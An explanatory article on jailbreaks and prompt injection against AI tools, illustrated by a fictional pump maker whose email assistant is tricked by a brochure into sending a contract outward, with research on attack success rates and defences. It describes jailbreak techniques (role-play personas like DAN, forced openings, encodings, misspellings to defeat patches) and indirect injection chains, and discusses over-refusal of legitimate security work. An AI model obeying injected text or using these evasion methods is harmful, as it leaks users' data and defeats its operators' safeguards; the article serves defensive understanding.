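# Jailbreaking and misuse of generative AI in cybersecurity, and the weak security of deployed AI tools

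## How a deployed AI tool works and where its protections sit

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. The most important kind for computer security is the large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since 2022 these models have brought two security problems. People get around the models' safeguards and use them to attack computer systems. Organisations also install AI tools that outsiders can manipulate or break into, and the tools then leak the data they hold. Neither problem has a complete fix. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that no generative AI system then in use was immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

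### An assistant at a fictional company

Larkfield, a fictional maker of water pumps with 300 staff, has bought an AI assistant from a software vendor. The vendor has no language model of its own, so its product passes each request to a model that a large AI developer runs on the developer's servers. Three companies are therefore involved in every answer: the model developer, the product vendor and Larkfield, the deploying organisation.

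Staff type questions into a chat window. The assistant reads their email, searches the company's shared files and can send messages.

- Its data: the mailbox of the employee who asks, including whatever strangers have sent there; the shared drive, with contracts, customer records and a payroll folder that someone once opened to all staff by mistake; and the saved history of past conversations.
- Its permissions: to read all of that mailbox, to open any shared file the employee could open, and to send email and chat messages in the employee's name, with nobody approving them first.
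- Its outward channels: email to any address; chat messages, including those in channels Larkfield shares with suppliers; links and images in the assistant's answers, which the employee's browser may fetch from an outside server; and the connection to the vendor and the model developer, both of which keep conversations for a time.

Anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in front of this assistant, and the assistant can write to anyone.

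### What reaches the model

The model only takes in text and produces text, and the vendor's software does everything else, such as opening a mailbox. Suppose a sales manager asks what the harbour authority wanted changed in its contract. The software adds the question after the system prompt, which is the vendor's standing instructions describing the assistant's job and tools, and sends both to the model. The model returns a request, in a set format, to run a search. The software runs the search, adds the emails and files it finds below the question, and sends all the text back to the model. This can repeat several times before the model produces an answer or a message to send. A model that takes actions through tools in this way, over many steps, is called an agent.

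*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Markers called role tags divide the stream into system instructions, user messages, the model's own earlier output and tool results. The tags also set priority, so system instructions take precedence over user messages, and the model should use tool results as information without following any instructions in them.

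But developers train the ranking into a model, and nothing in the model's design enforces it. This is David C's central point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, someone types a command into a form field meant for a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the field's contents separately, so that the database engine never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no separate slot for contents and predicts the next token from all the text so far, so David C thinks injection attacks on models may never go away as SQL injection largely has.

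In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares language models to the old telephone network. Language models receive commands and data through the same channel, just as the telephone network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A whistle at the right pitch could operate the telephone switch until the phone companies moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s.

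Several companies contribute text to the stream, so someone has to be responsible for each piece. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) proposes assigning that responsibility according to how the customer obtained the tool. The framework comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS.

| Part of the stream | Finished product, as at Larkfield | Customer's own tool on a managed platform | Customer's own tool on rented machines |
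|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Product vendor | Customer | Customer |
| Retrieved documents | Product vendor | Shared | Customer |
| Prompts for calling tools | Product vendor | Agent-platform provider | Customer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer |

CoSAI states that every component should have exactly one accountable party, so labelling a component "shared" contradicts that principle. The entry for retrieved documents also somewhat understates Larkfield's responsibility. The vendor's software fetches the files, but Larkfield left the payroll folder open, and elsewhere the framework makes customers responsible for classifying their own data.

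### The layers of protection

The protections of a deployed AI tool, from the model outward, are safety training, classifiers, account and access controls, later review of logs, and the ordinary security of the surrounding software. Anthropic listed the first four when it described the cyber safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026. OpenAI describes a similar approach, with refusals by the model, classifiers, and detection and disruption after the fact.

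Before release, the model developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and, more recently, to ignore commands that appear in tool results. This safety training creates a strong tendency but no guarantee, and users found ways around it from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in September, shows that its success rate in resisting commands planted in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's automated tests. That still leaves roughly one failure in 480. The attacks also came from GPT-Red, the same line of automated attackers that OpenAI uses in training, and a patient human attacker could try methods that GPT-Red doesn't use.

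A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The model developer runs classifiers on its own service, and other companies can add theirs. In its guidance on who secures what in an AI product, Microsoft expects the platform to filter inputs and outputs, and the application to inspect retrieved content and its exchanges with plugins. Setting a classifier's threshold is hard because a stricter threshold also blocks more harmless requests.

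Classifiers on the developer's servers don't protect a model that runs somewhere else. If Larkfield downloaded an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can run and alter, it would get whatever safety training is in the files and would have to add any other protections itself. CoSAI makes the customer responsible for all guardrails and monitoring in that arrangement, but a criminal who downloads the same files has no reason to add any.

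Account and access controls limit who may use a model and for what, and the model developer holds one set of them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a scheme in February that gives fuller use of its models to people doing security work whom it has grounds to trust. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers. Individual researchers could apply only for Defense Access, while the US government took part in reviewing every organisation that sought Specialized Access. Developers can also withdraw access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of programming documentation, warns that the company may temporarily cut off access after suspicious traffic to its most cyber-capable models. If the customer has not labelled its individual users, the cut-off may cover its whole organisation. A vendor like Larkfield's that doesn't label its users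 carefully could therefore lose service for all its clients because of one user at one client.

The deploying organisation holds the other set of controls, which determine which staff may use the assistant and what it may open on their behalf. A model developer's approval does not replace these controls. According to the same OpenAI page, customers with trusted access are still responsible for configuring their own tools and environment. OpenAI tells them to check sensitive tool calls before they run, set file and network boundaries, and keep audit logs.

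Reviewing logs catches misuse that checks on single requests miss. According to OpenAI's system card, a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful whole. Finding the pattern requires records, so Anthropic's verification programme requires data retention by default, though some customers may be exempt. A company that has its AI provider store nothing therefore gives up this kind of review.

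Larkfield also needs its own logs, because the model developer's reviewers look for customers who abuse the model and cannot tell whether a particular contract should have left Larkfield. David C advises builders of such systems to record enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed tool calls deserve attention, since an attacker will probably need several tries before an attack works.

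Other protections predate language models, such as passwords, software updates, file permissions, and the separation of one customer's data from another's. The vendor must secure its product, the cloud platform must keep its tenants apart, and Larkfield must look after its accounts and folders. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* argues that an agent amplifies any weakness in these protections. For example, for years an employee could find the payroll folder only by chance, but now an employee can find it by asking the AI tool about salaries.

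Microsoft considers the design of the application the decisive layer because it is the only one that builders fully control. The design determines what the agent may do, which data it may use, and when a person must approve. Microsoft sells products for this purpose, but its reasoning is sound, because no prompt can make an agent use a permission it doesn't have. Microsoft also wants every agent to have an identity separate from its user's. Larkfield's assistant has no separate identity. It sends mail in the employee's name, and the mail log doesn't record whether the employee or the assistant wrote a message. Larkfield bought a finished product, so it can change this only if the vendor offers the setting.

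When something goes wrong, all these parties share the blame. In CoSAI's example, an attacker's text gets past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal records from a connected database. The model developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it. The platform is responsible for isolation that limits the spread. The application's developer is responsible for the missing input checks and for letting the chatbot reach the records. The deploying organisation is responsible for deciding what data the chatbot could use and for its response to the incident. CoSAI leaves the consequences to law and contracts. The public may simply hold the deployer to account. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made Air Canada pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy.

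### Jailbreak, prompt injection and breach

Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. The two differ in who attacks whom, and both differ from an ordinary break-in.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes prompts that get past the model's safeguards. For example, a criminal with an ordinary account might obtain ransomware by presenting the request as role-play.

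The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes the tool follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its owner or user. The injection is indirect when the attacker puts the text in something the tool reads later, such as an email, a file or a web page. For example, a stranger emails Larkfield a brochure with hidden instructions. When the sales manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant forwards a contract to the stranger, following the hidden instructions.

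A conventional breach of the AI service does not require deceiving the model. For example, an intruder could find the vendor's database of saved conversations on the open internet, with no password, and copy it.

Some attacks have features of both jailbreaks and prompt injections. CoSAI describes how a customer got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. The user was the attacker, as in a jailbreak, but the target was the dealership's instructions to its own tool. Under the definition in OpenAI's system card, this would be a "direct" prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the system or its developer.

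The distinction matters when someone has to fix the problem. The model developer is mainly responsible for addressing jailbreaks, because it controls the training, the classifiers and the accounts. The developer can only make prompt injection less likely to succeed, and the damage depends on what the tool can do. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool connected to the model. At Larkfield, that attacker could search the sales manager's mail and files and send the results anywhere. The vendor's database also had no password, which safety training could not have fixed.

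### Why cybersecurity is a hard field for safeguards

A developer can refuse nearly every request about how to spread a dangerous pathogen and inconvenience few people, because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to ask. Refusing requests about breaking into computer systems would inconvenience more legitimate users. Companies pay professionals to break into their systems and report how they did it, and those professionals ask a model for much the same things a criminal would. Such capabilities are called dual use because they serve both defenders and attackers. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's announcement of its trusted-access scheme, may come in the same words from a programmer about to repair the code or from someone who intends to exploit it.

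Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 safeguards sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and the theft of data.
- High-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a way in.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other models can already find.
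- Benign use, which covers debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits outright, such as evading security software, but it prohibits them because of the harm they can do. It says that whether a request in the high-risk category is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Neither is reliably clear from the text of a request, since anyone can claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore expected to block work in this category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

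Even the treatment of a single activity can change as competing models improve. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model could find, and to allow the discovery of flaws that many models could find, since it reasons that an attacker gains little from the latter. This standard depends on capability gain, meaning what an attacker can do with a model that existing tools did not already allow, which changes every time a competitor releases a better model.

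Overly cautious refusals hurt defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that earlier models had refused dual-use questions from some of OpenAI's security partners. OpenAI had accepted this trade-off in December 2025, when it wrote that no system could guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work. Verifying customers eases the problem because the developer can then judge the person as well as the request. However, it also gives attackers a reason to steal verified accounts, and OpenAI's system card lists compromised trusted identities among the threats the company plans for.

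## 2022 to 2024: The first jailbreaks and why refusals gave way

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot of its kind to reach a mass audience, on 30 November 2022. It refused to answer some questions, such as how to start a car without the key, but within a day users had found ways to make it answer. Most of these methods reframed a request without changing its substance. A user might ask for the same instructions as a poem, as dialogue in a play, or as the words of an invented character with no rules.

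OpenAI seems to have reacted within days. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a blog post from 5 December 2022, tested the tricks then in circulation, using the car question each time. Telling ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode had worked on 4 December. A day later, ChatGPT replied that it had only its default mode, but longer instructions for entering a mode with a different name still worked. Asking for a rap or a piece of code worked some of the time. Another popular trick, stating something false so that the chatbot would correct it, produced nothing that couldn't be obtained by asking directly.

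The best-known invented character was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to Vice, users told ChatGPT that it was DAN, a different AI model that followed different rules from OpenAI's. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes a 22-year-old student who used DAN to get an opinion of Hitler, which ChatGPT would probably have declined to give otherwise.

By spring 2023, jailbreaking had become a hobby. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, profiled Alex Albert, a computer science student who ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors posted prompts and voted on how well they worked. One prompt on the site got lock-picking instructions out of the original ChatGPT but worked only occasionally on GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model. OpenAI said it learned from people who pushed its models' limits, and it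 warned, suspended or banned users who kept breaking its rules. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, expected "sort of a race" in which fixes would disable some jailbreaks and users would find others.

There was already some reason to doubt that developers would win the contest with jailbreakers. Before ChatGPT came out, the AI safety group Redwood Research had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence, a far narrower task than the one OpenAI had taken on. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model became reluctant to include violence, but clever prompts could always get around the training.

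### What a year of patching achieved

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

The researchers then asked forbidden questions of three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. When the questions included a jailbreak prompt from one of the larger communities, the March 2023 version answered 68.5% of them on average, the June version 67.1%, and the November version 10.3%.

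The March average overstates the jailbreaks' effect because the model answered 41% of the questions without one. It seldom refused questions on topics such as political lobbying and financial advice. The effect is clearer for questions about malware (malicious software). GPT-3.5 answered 8.7% of those without a jailbreak, 64% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the most effective one.

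In the November results, the new version answered far fewer questions with an old jailbreak attached than when asked directly. It even refused to add one and one when an old jailbreak prompt was attached. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard, and the refused sum suggests that this safeguard was detecting the wording of the jailbreaks rather than harm in the questions.

If so, rewording the prompts should have defeated the patch, and it largely did. Misspelling a tenth of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average prompt recovered less, reaching 38.8% at best. The patch therefore still weakened many jailbreaks after rewording, but an attacker needs only one that works. The researchers usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to find one that worked better than the blocked prompt.

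### How safety training works, and two reasons it fails

A developer trains a chatbot's model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text, and in doing so picks up languages, programming, file formats and a good deal about crime. The developer then trains it to follow instructions. In safety training, people or other models judge which of its answers to a harmful request are better, and the developer turns these preferences into a score. Further training makes high-scoring answers, in this case refusals, more likely. The developer typically also lowers the score if the model drifts too far from its earlier version, since it could otherwise lose much of its skill.

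None of these stages deletes what the model learned in pretraining. Safety training makes the model more likely to refuse certain kinds of request, and a jailbreak reduces that likelihood.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One, which it called competing objectives, is that a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has also learned to obey harmless instructions and to continue a text plausibly. An attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer that, if obeyed, leaves little room for a refusal. Once the reply has started cooperatively, a refusal would be an improbable continuation, so the model tends to carry on.

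To check this, the researchers kept the harmful requests the same and changed the instructions added to them. One attack, which dictated how the answer should open, got GPT-4 to answer about seven of 32 requests. When they replaced the dictated opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 answered about two. Another attack, which forbade the usual phrases of refusal, worked on about eight requests, but on none when they reversed its rules.

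The other reason is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. Pretraining includes nearly every form of writing on the internet, while safety training uses fewer and more ordinary examples. An attacker can therefore put a request into a form that the model can process but that safety training probably left out, such as a text encoding meant for computers. The model can then follow the request but has not been trained to refuse it in that form.

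This kind of failure can get worse as models improve. When requests were written in one common encoding, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave harmful answers to about one in 32. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to about a third.

Wei and colleagues drew their 32 requests from the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety testing, so the models should have been well prepared for them. One combination of techniques got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, and another got Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to answer 84%. For every request, at least one of the attacks worked on each model. The researchers also tested their three best attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

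Claude's results also show the limits of training a model against a known attack. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused every role-play attack. But it also refused a harmless question framed as role-play, much as GPT-3.5 later refused to add one and one, and the training did not protect it against the other attacks.

The researchers labelled the answers by hand but counted any on-topic reply as a success, without checking its accuracy. They also had no access to the companies' training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a prominent hypothesis and described the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the second cause with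 a test that combined attacks a model's defences can stop individually. The account is convincing, but it is much better for explaining past jailbreaks than for predicting which disguise will come next.

If Wei and colleagues are right, larger models and more data won't solve the problem on their own. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers reward, which doesn't change with a model's size, and safety training has to cover each new ability a model gains. They argued that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode a message can't detect the harm in it. The filters of 2023 fell short. The best of three that Shen and colleagues added to GPT-3.5 cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by only nine percentage points, though developers have since built much stronger classifiers.

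### Automated attacks and the criminal chatbots of 2023

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that software could find jailbreaks automatically, and that jailbreaks found on open models also worked on commercial ones. Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand. The finding undercut the idea that patching would suffice, because developers who patch one wording at a time can only keep up while new wordings are scarce. Attackers could now develop a jailbreak on a downloaded model, where the developer couldn't see them, and then use it on a commercial service. The researchers pointed to image recognition, where similar attacks had persisted for years and hardly anyone used the best defences because they were slow and made the systems less accurate. They suggested looking for alternatives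 to repairing models that can already produce harmful content.

In 2023, sellers offered criminals WormGPT and similar services as chatbots without safeguards. Investigators found that these products were often existing models resold under a new name, or thin wrappers that passed the buyer's request to another company's model, typically with a jailbreak prompt attached. Shen and colleagues noted that jailbreak prompts were increasingly appearing in underground services aimed at public models.

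Such a wrapper added little capability, since its buyers paid for something close to what hobbyists were posting for free. It could also stop working when the company whose model it used patched the jailbreak prompt or closed the seller's account.

A seller could avoid that risk by running an open-weight model. Dolly, an early one whose licence allowed commercial use, answered 86.7% of Shen and colleagues' malware questions without a jailbreak. However, the researchers measured only whether the model answered, which is far from showing that it could write working malware.

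### How resistant models look in 2026

Developers have long since replaced the models in these studies. Two comparisons from 2026 tested newer models, but neither included that year's leading models, and both used researchers' attacks rather than prompts recovered from real attackers.

In *SoK*, a systematisation of jailbreak research published in May, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 known attacks against ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The average success rate across the attacks ranged from 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and was 59.2% on GPT-3.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the paper gives about 17% in its discussion but 23.2% in its detailed results.

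Xu and colleagues see a "qualitative leap" in recent models, which they attribute to heavier testing and to training that makes models reason about safety before answering. Their figures support this for only some developers. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, scored 61.8%, slightly worse than GPT-3.5.

Averaging over attacks also makes a model look more resistant than it is, because a real attacker can choose the attack that works best. Success rates against Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1% to 79.5%, depending on the attack. Claude was the second most resistant of the ten models by average success rate, but it ranks fourth by the success rate of the most effective attack on each model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is the most resistant by that measure, at 64%.

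Reported success rates depend on how researchers decide whether an attack has succeeded. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most large studies use an automated judge, usually another language model. Xu and colleagues compared several judges with human labels. A group of models that assessed each answer from different angles came within 0.34 percentage points of the success rate based on human labels, while a single model answering yes or no was off by 11.66 points. Judges erred when a reply merely began in an agreeable tone or when harmful content appeared inside a fictional story, so disguises that get past a model's safety training can also mislead the judge.

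A much smaller study shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of judge. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave seven small open-weight models 250 prompts each and scored each answer in two ways. Their main judge was a language model, which labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The other was a simple rule that counted an answer as a success if it was at least 50 characters long and contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

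| Model | Judge model: harmful or partly harmful | Judge model: harmful only | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable of the seven models by the simple rule, but the most resistant if only fully harmful answers count. Much of this difference arises because the rule's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, while Llama-3.1 often wrote curly ones. As a result, the rule counted at least 49 of its refusals as successful attacks, nearly half of the model's apparent failures.

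The judge model is more sensible, but it is Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, and it was given only the first 500 characters of each answer. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked either judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge model had. After seeing the results, they also decided to count partly harmful answers as successes. Their headline result is that disguised or encoded requests succeeded 62.3% of the time, but this falls to 7.1% if only fully harmful answers count.

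The two studies also seem to disagree about a simple defence, adding a reminder of the safety rules to the system prompt. Niloy and Rahaman found that it cut successful attacks on Mistral-7B from 50% to 10%, in a test of 20 prompts scored by the faulty rule. Xu and colleagues found that on the same family of models it did almost nothing against four of their 13 attacks. The choice of attacks may explain much of the difference. Niloy and Rahaman tested the reminder only against role-play and disguised text. In Xu and colleagues' results, it also did fairly well against requests in cipher or in other languages, stopping 55% and 78% respectively of the attacks that had worked without it.

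## 2023 to 2024: Companies connect assistants to their own data

Employees can leak company data without any attacker by pasting it into a public chatbot. In early April 2023, Korean media reported that staff in Samsung's chip division had done this three times, shortly after the company lifted an earlier ban on ChatGPT. According to PC Gamer's *Samsung's chip boffins couldn't help but tell ChatGPT their secrets*, one employee pasted in source code from a program used in the chip plant to try to fix an error. Another shared an entire meeting so that ChatGPT would write the minutes, according to Gordon (2023) in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. A Samsung spokesperson at first declined to confirm or deny the leaks, according to Tom's Hardware, but the company acknowledged in an internal memo of 1 May that engineers had uploaded source code.

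The memo banned generative AI tools on Samsung's computers, tablets, phones and internal networks. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2023), Samsung was concerned that chatbot providers store what users type on their own servers, where it would be hard for Samsung to retrieve or delete. Samsung also worried that other users might see the text, because OpenAI could use ChatGPT conversations to train its models. Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* says it is unclear whether any of Samsung's information reached another user.

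Other companies had acted earlier. Amazon warned its staff in January not to upload confidential information, and in February JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup banned or restricted ChatGPT. In late April OpenAI announced a setting that let users keep their conversations out of training, and said it would exclude business subscribers' conversations automatically. These changes addressed the concern about training, but companies still could not retrieve text that was already on OpenAI's servers.

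Samsung called its ban temporary and said it was building its own tools for translation, summaries and programming. The chip division, where the leaks had happened, restricted chatbots but did not ban them entirely, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Samsung could only tell staff not to enter company information into AI tools on personal devices, and threaten to dismiss those who did. Such bans are hard to enforce and can encourage shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval or knowledge.

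### From the chat window to the mailbox

The original ChatGPT could draw only on its training and on what the user typed. Vendors soon added retrieval, the kind of search that Larkfield's assistant runs on mail and files, and plug-ins, which let a model use other services. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) lists Bing Chat, Google's Bard, Microsoft 365 Copilot and many ChatGPT plug-ins among the products that companies announced within months of ChatGPT's release. Staff no longer had to paste in company data because the assistant could fetch it, but the assistant also fetched text written by outsiders.

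People already knew that text a model was asked to process could take control of it. In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, to translate a passage containing a command. GPT-3 followed the command, even when the request warned that the passage might contain a trick. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, because programmers cause both by joining their own instructions to a stranger's text. Days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

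Willison hoped that OpenAI would let programmers send instructions and data separately, as they do with a database. One GPT-3 model already had a separate field for each, but commands in the data field still worked. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, as language models were then designed.

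In these early examples, the attacker typed the text into the tool. Greshake and colleagues introduced and named the indirect form. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models that could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. In one test, a malicious email made the assistant forward it to people in the user's address book, so it could have spread from mailbox to mailbox. In another, the assistant saved part of the attacker's instructions in its notes. After the researchers reset the assistant, the instructions took effect again when the user asked it to read those notes.

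Researchers also tested Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser. Hidden text on the page changed Bing Chat's behaviour, often for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but it accepted similar text from a page. Microsoft apparently screened users' messages but not retrieved content.

The researchers did not measure how often their attacks worked. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or the ChatGPT plug-ins, so they ran the self-forwarding email only on their mock assistant. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, became much less effective in larger programs. But most of the attacks took little skill to write, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show this. The attacks often worked at the first attempt.

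### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C argued that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced programmers to expect a similar fix.

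He begins with a case where prompt injection resembles SQL injection. A recruiter's software uses a model to check whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In both kinds of attack, text supplied as data ends up acting as an instruction.

In a database, however, instructions and data are distinct. The database engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. A parameterised query relies on this difference by sending the two separately. This works because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets software determine exactly where a command begins and ends. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

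A language model processes the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV in the same way. Developers can train a model to prioritise some parts of its input, mark other parts as data, or try to detect injected commands. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. They make attacks harder, and he recommends some of them, but he warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. He especially distrusts filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

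He proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in other software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises builders to limit the damage with ordinary software whose behaviour doesn't depend on the model. He favours a rule that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever sent the text it is reading. Under that rule, Larkfield's assistant would have no access to company files while reading a stranger's email. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he says, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

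Finally, he fears that as companies build generative AI into most of their software, they will face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many of their websites without protecting them. Safer defaults came only after about a decade of breaches.

Experiments support much of this. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which role the model was assigning to a piece of text. The training passages differed only in their role tags, so the classifiers could not rely on wording. When the wording and the tag conflicted, the model's internal activity mostly matched the wording. For example, text that sounded like a user's request registered as one even when it was tagged as a tool result. In 1,000 attempts to make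 agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

A developer can also build a distinction between instructions and data into the model, which somewhat weakens David C's claim that there is none. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding wherever it came from. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed several small open-weight models to rotate the embeddings of data by a fixed amount. The surrounding software decides what counts as data, so an attacker can't forge the mark by writing a particular phrase. Without any training against attacks, the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set of attacks and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. This is about as close as anyone has come to a parameterised query inside a model,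 but many of the attacks still worked because the model could distinguish data more easily without being forced to ignore commands in it.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue mathematically that no safeguard inside such a model can be perfect. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must decide whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

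½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the observer would still be wrong once in a hundred times.

The embeddings of single words certainly overlap to some extent, since "send" is the same word in a system prompt and in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that there is also an overlap in the deeper layers, where the model has taken the context into account. Their main theorem is that the model can't be guaranteed to make the same decision, for example about whether to use a tool, when someone rewrites the same content in another encoding. This is slightly different from resistance to injection, since a model that obeyed every injected command in every encoding would still be consistent. The mathematics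 is therefore good reason not to expect a guarantee, but it doesn't show how rare failures could become. OpenAI's test results for GPT-6 Astra suggest they can become fairly rare, at least against the attacks OpenAI tried.

Even perfect separation would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that false data can misdirect an agent that follows no outside instructions. For example, an invoice sent to Larkfield could contain the wrong bank account number and no commands.

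### How the contract leaves Larkfield

The brochure attack on Larkfield takes four steps.

1. A stranger's brochure arrives in the sales manager's mailbox. Hidden text in it tells the assistant to find the harbour authority's contract and send it to an outside address.
2. The manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The software fetches the new messages, including the brochure, and adds them to the model's input.
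3. The model returns a request to search the shared drive for the contract. The manager is allowed to open that file, so the software adds it to the model's input.
4. The model returns a request to email the contract to the stranger, and the software sends it in the manager's name.

The software checked only whether the manager had permission for each action, which she did. It could not check whether she had asked for it, so the actions went through without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

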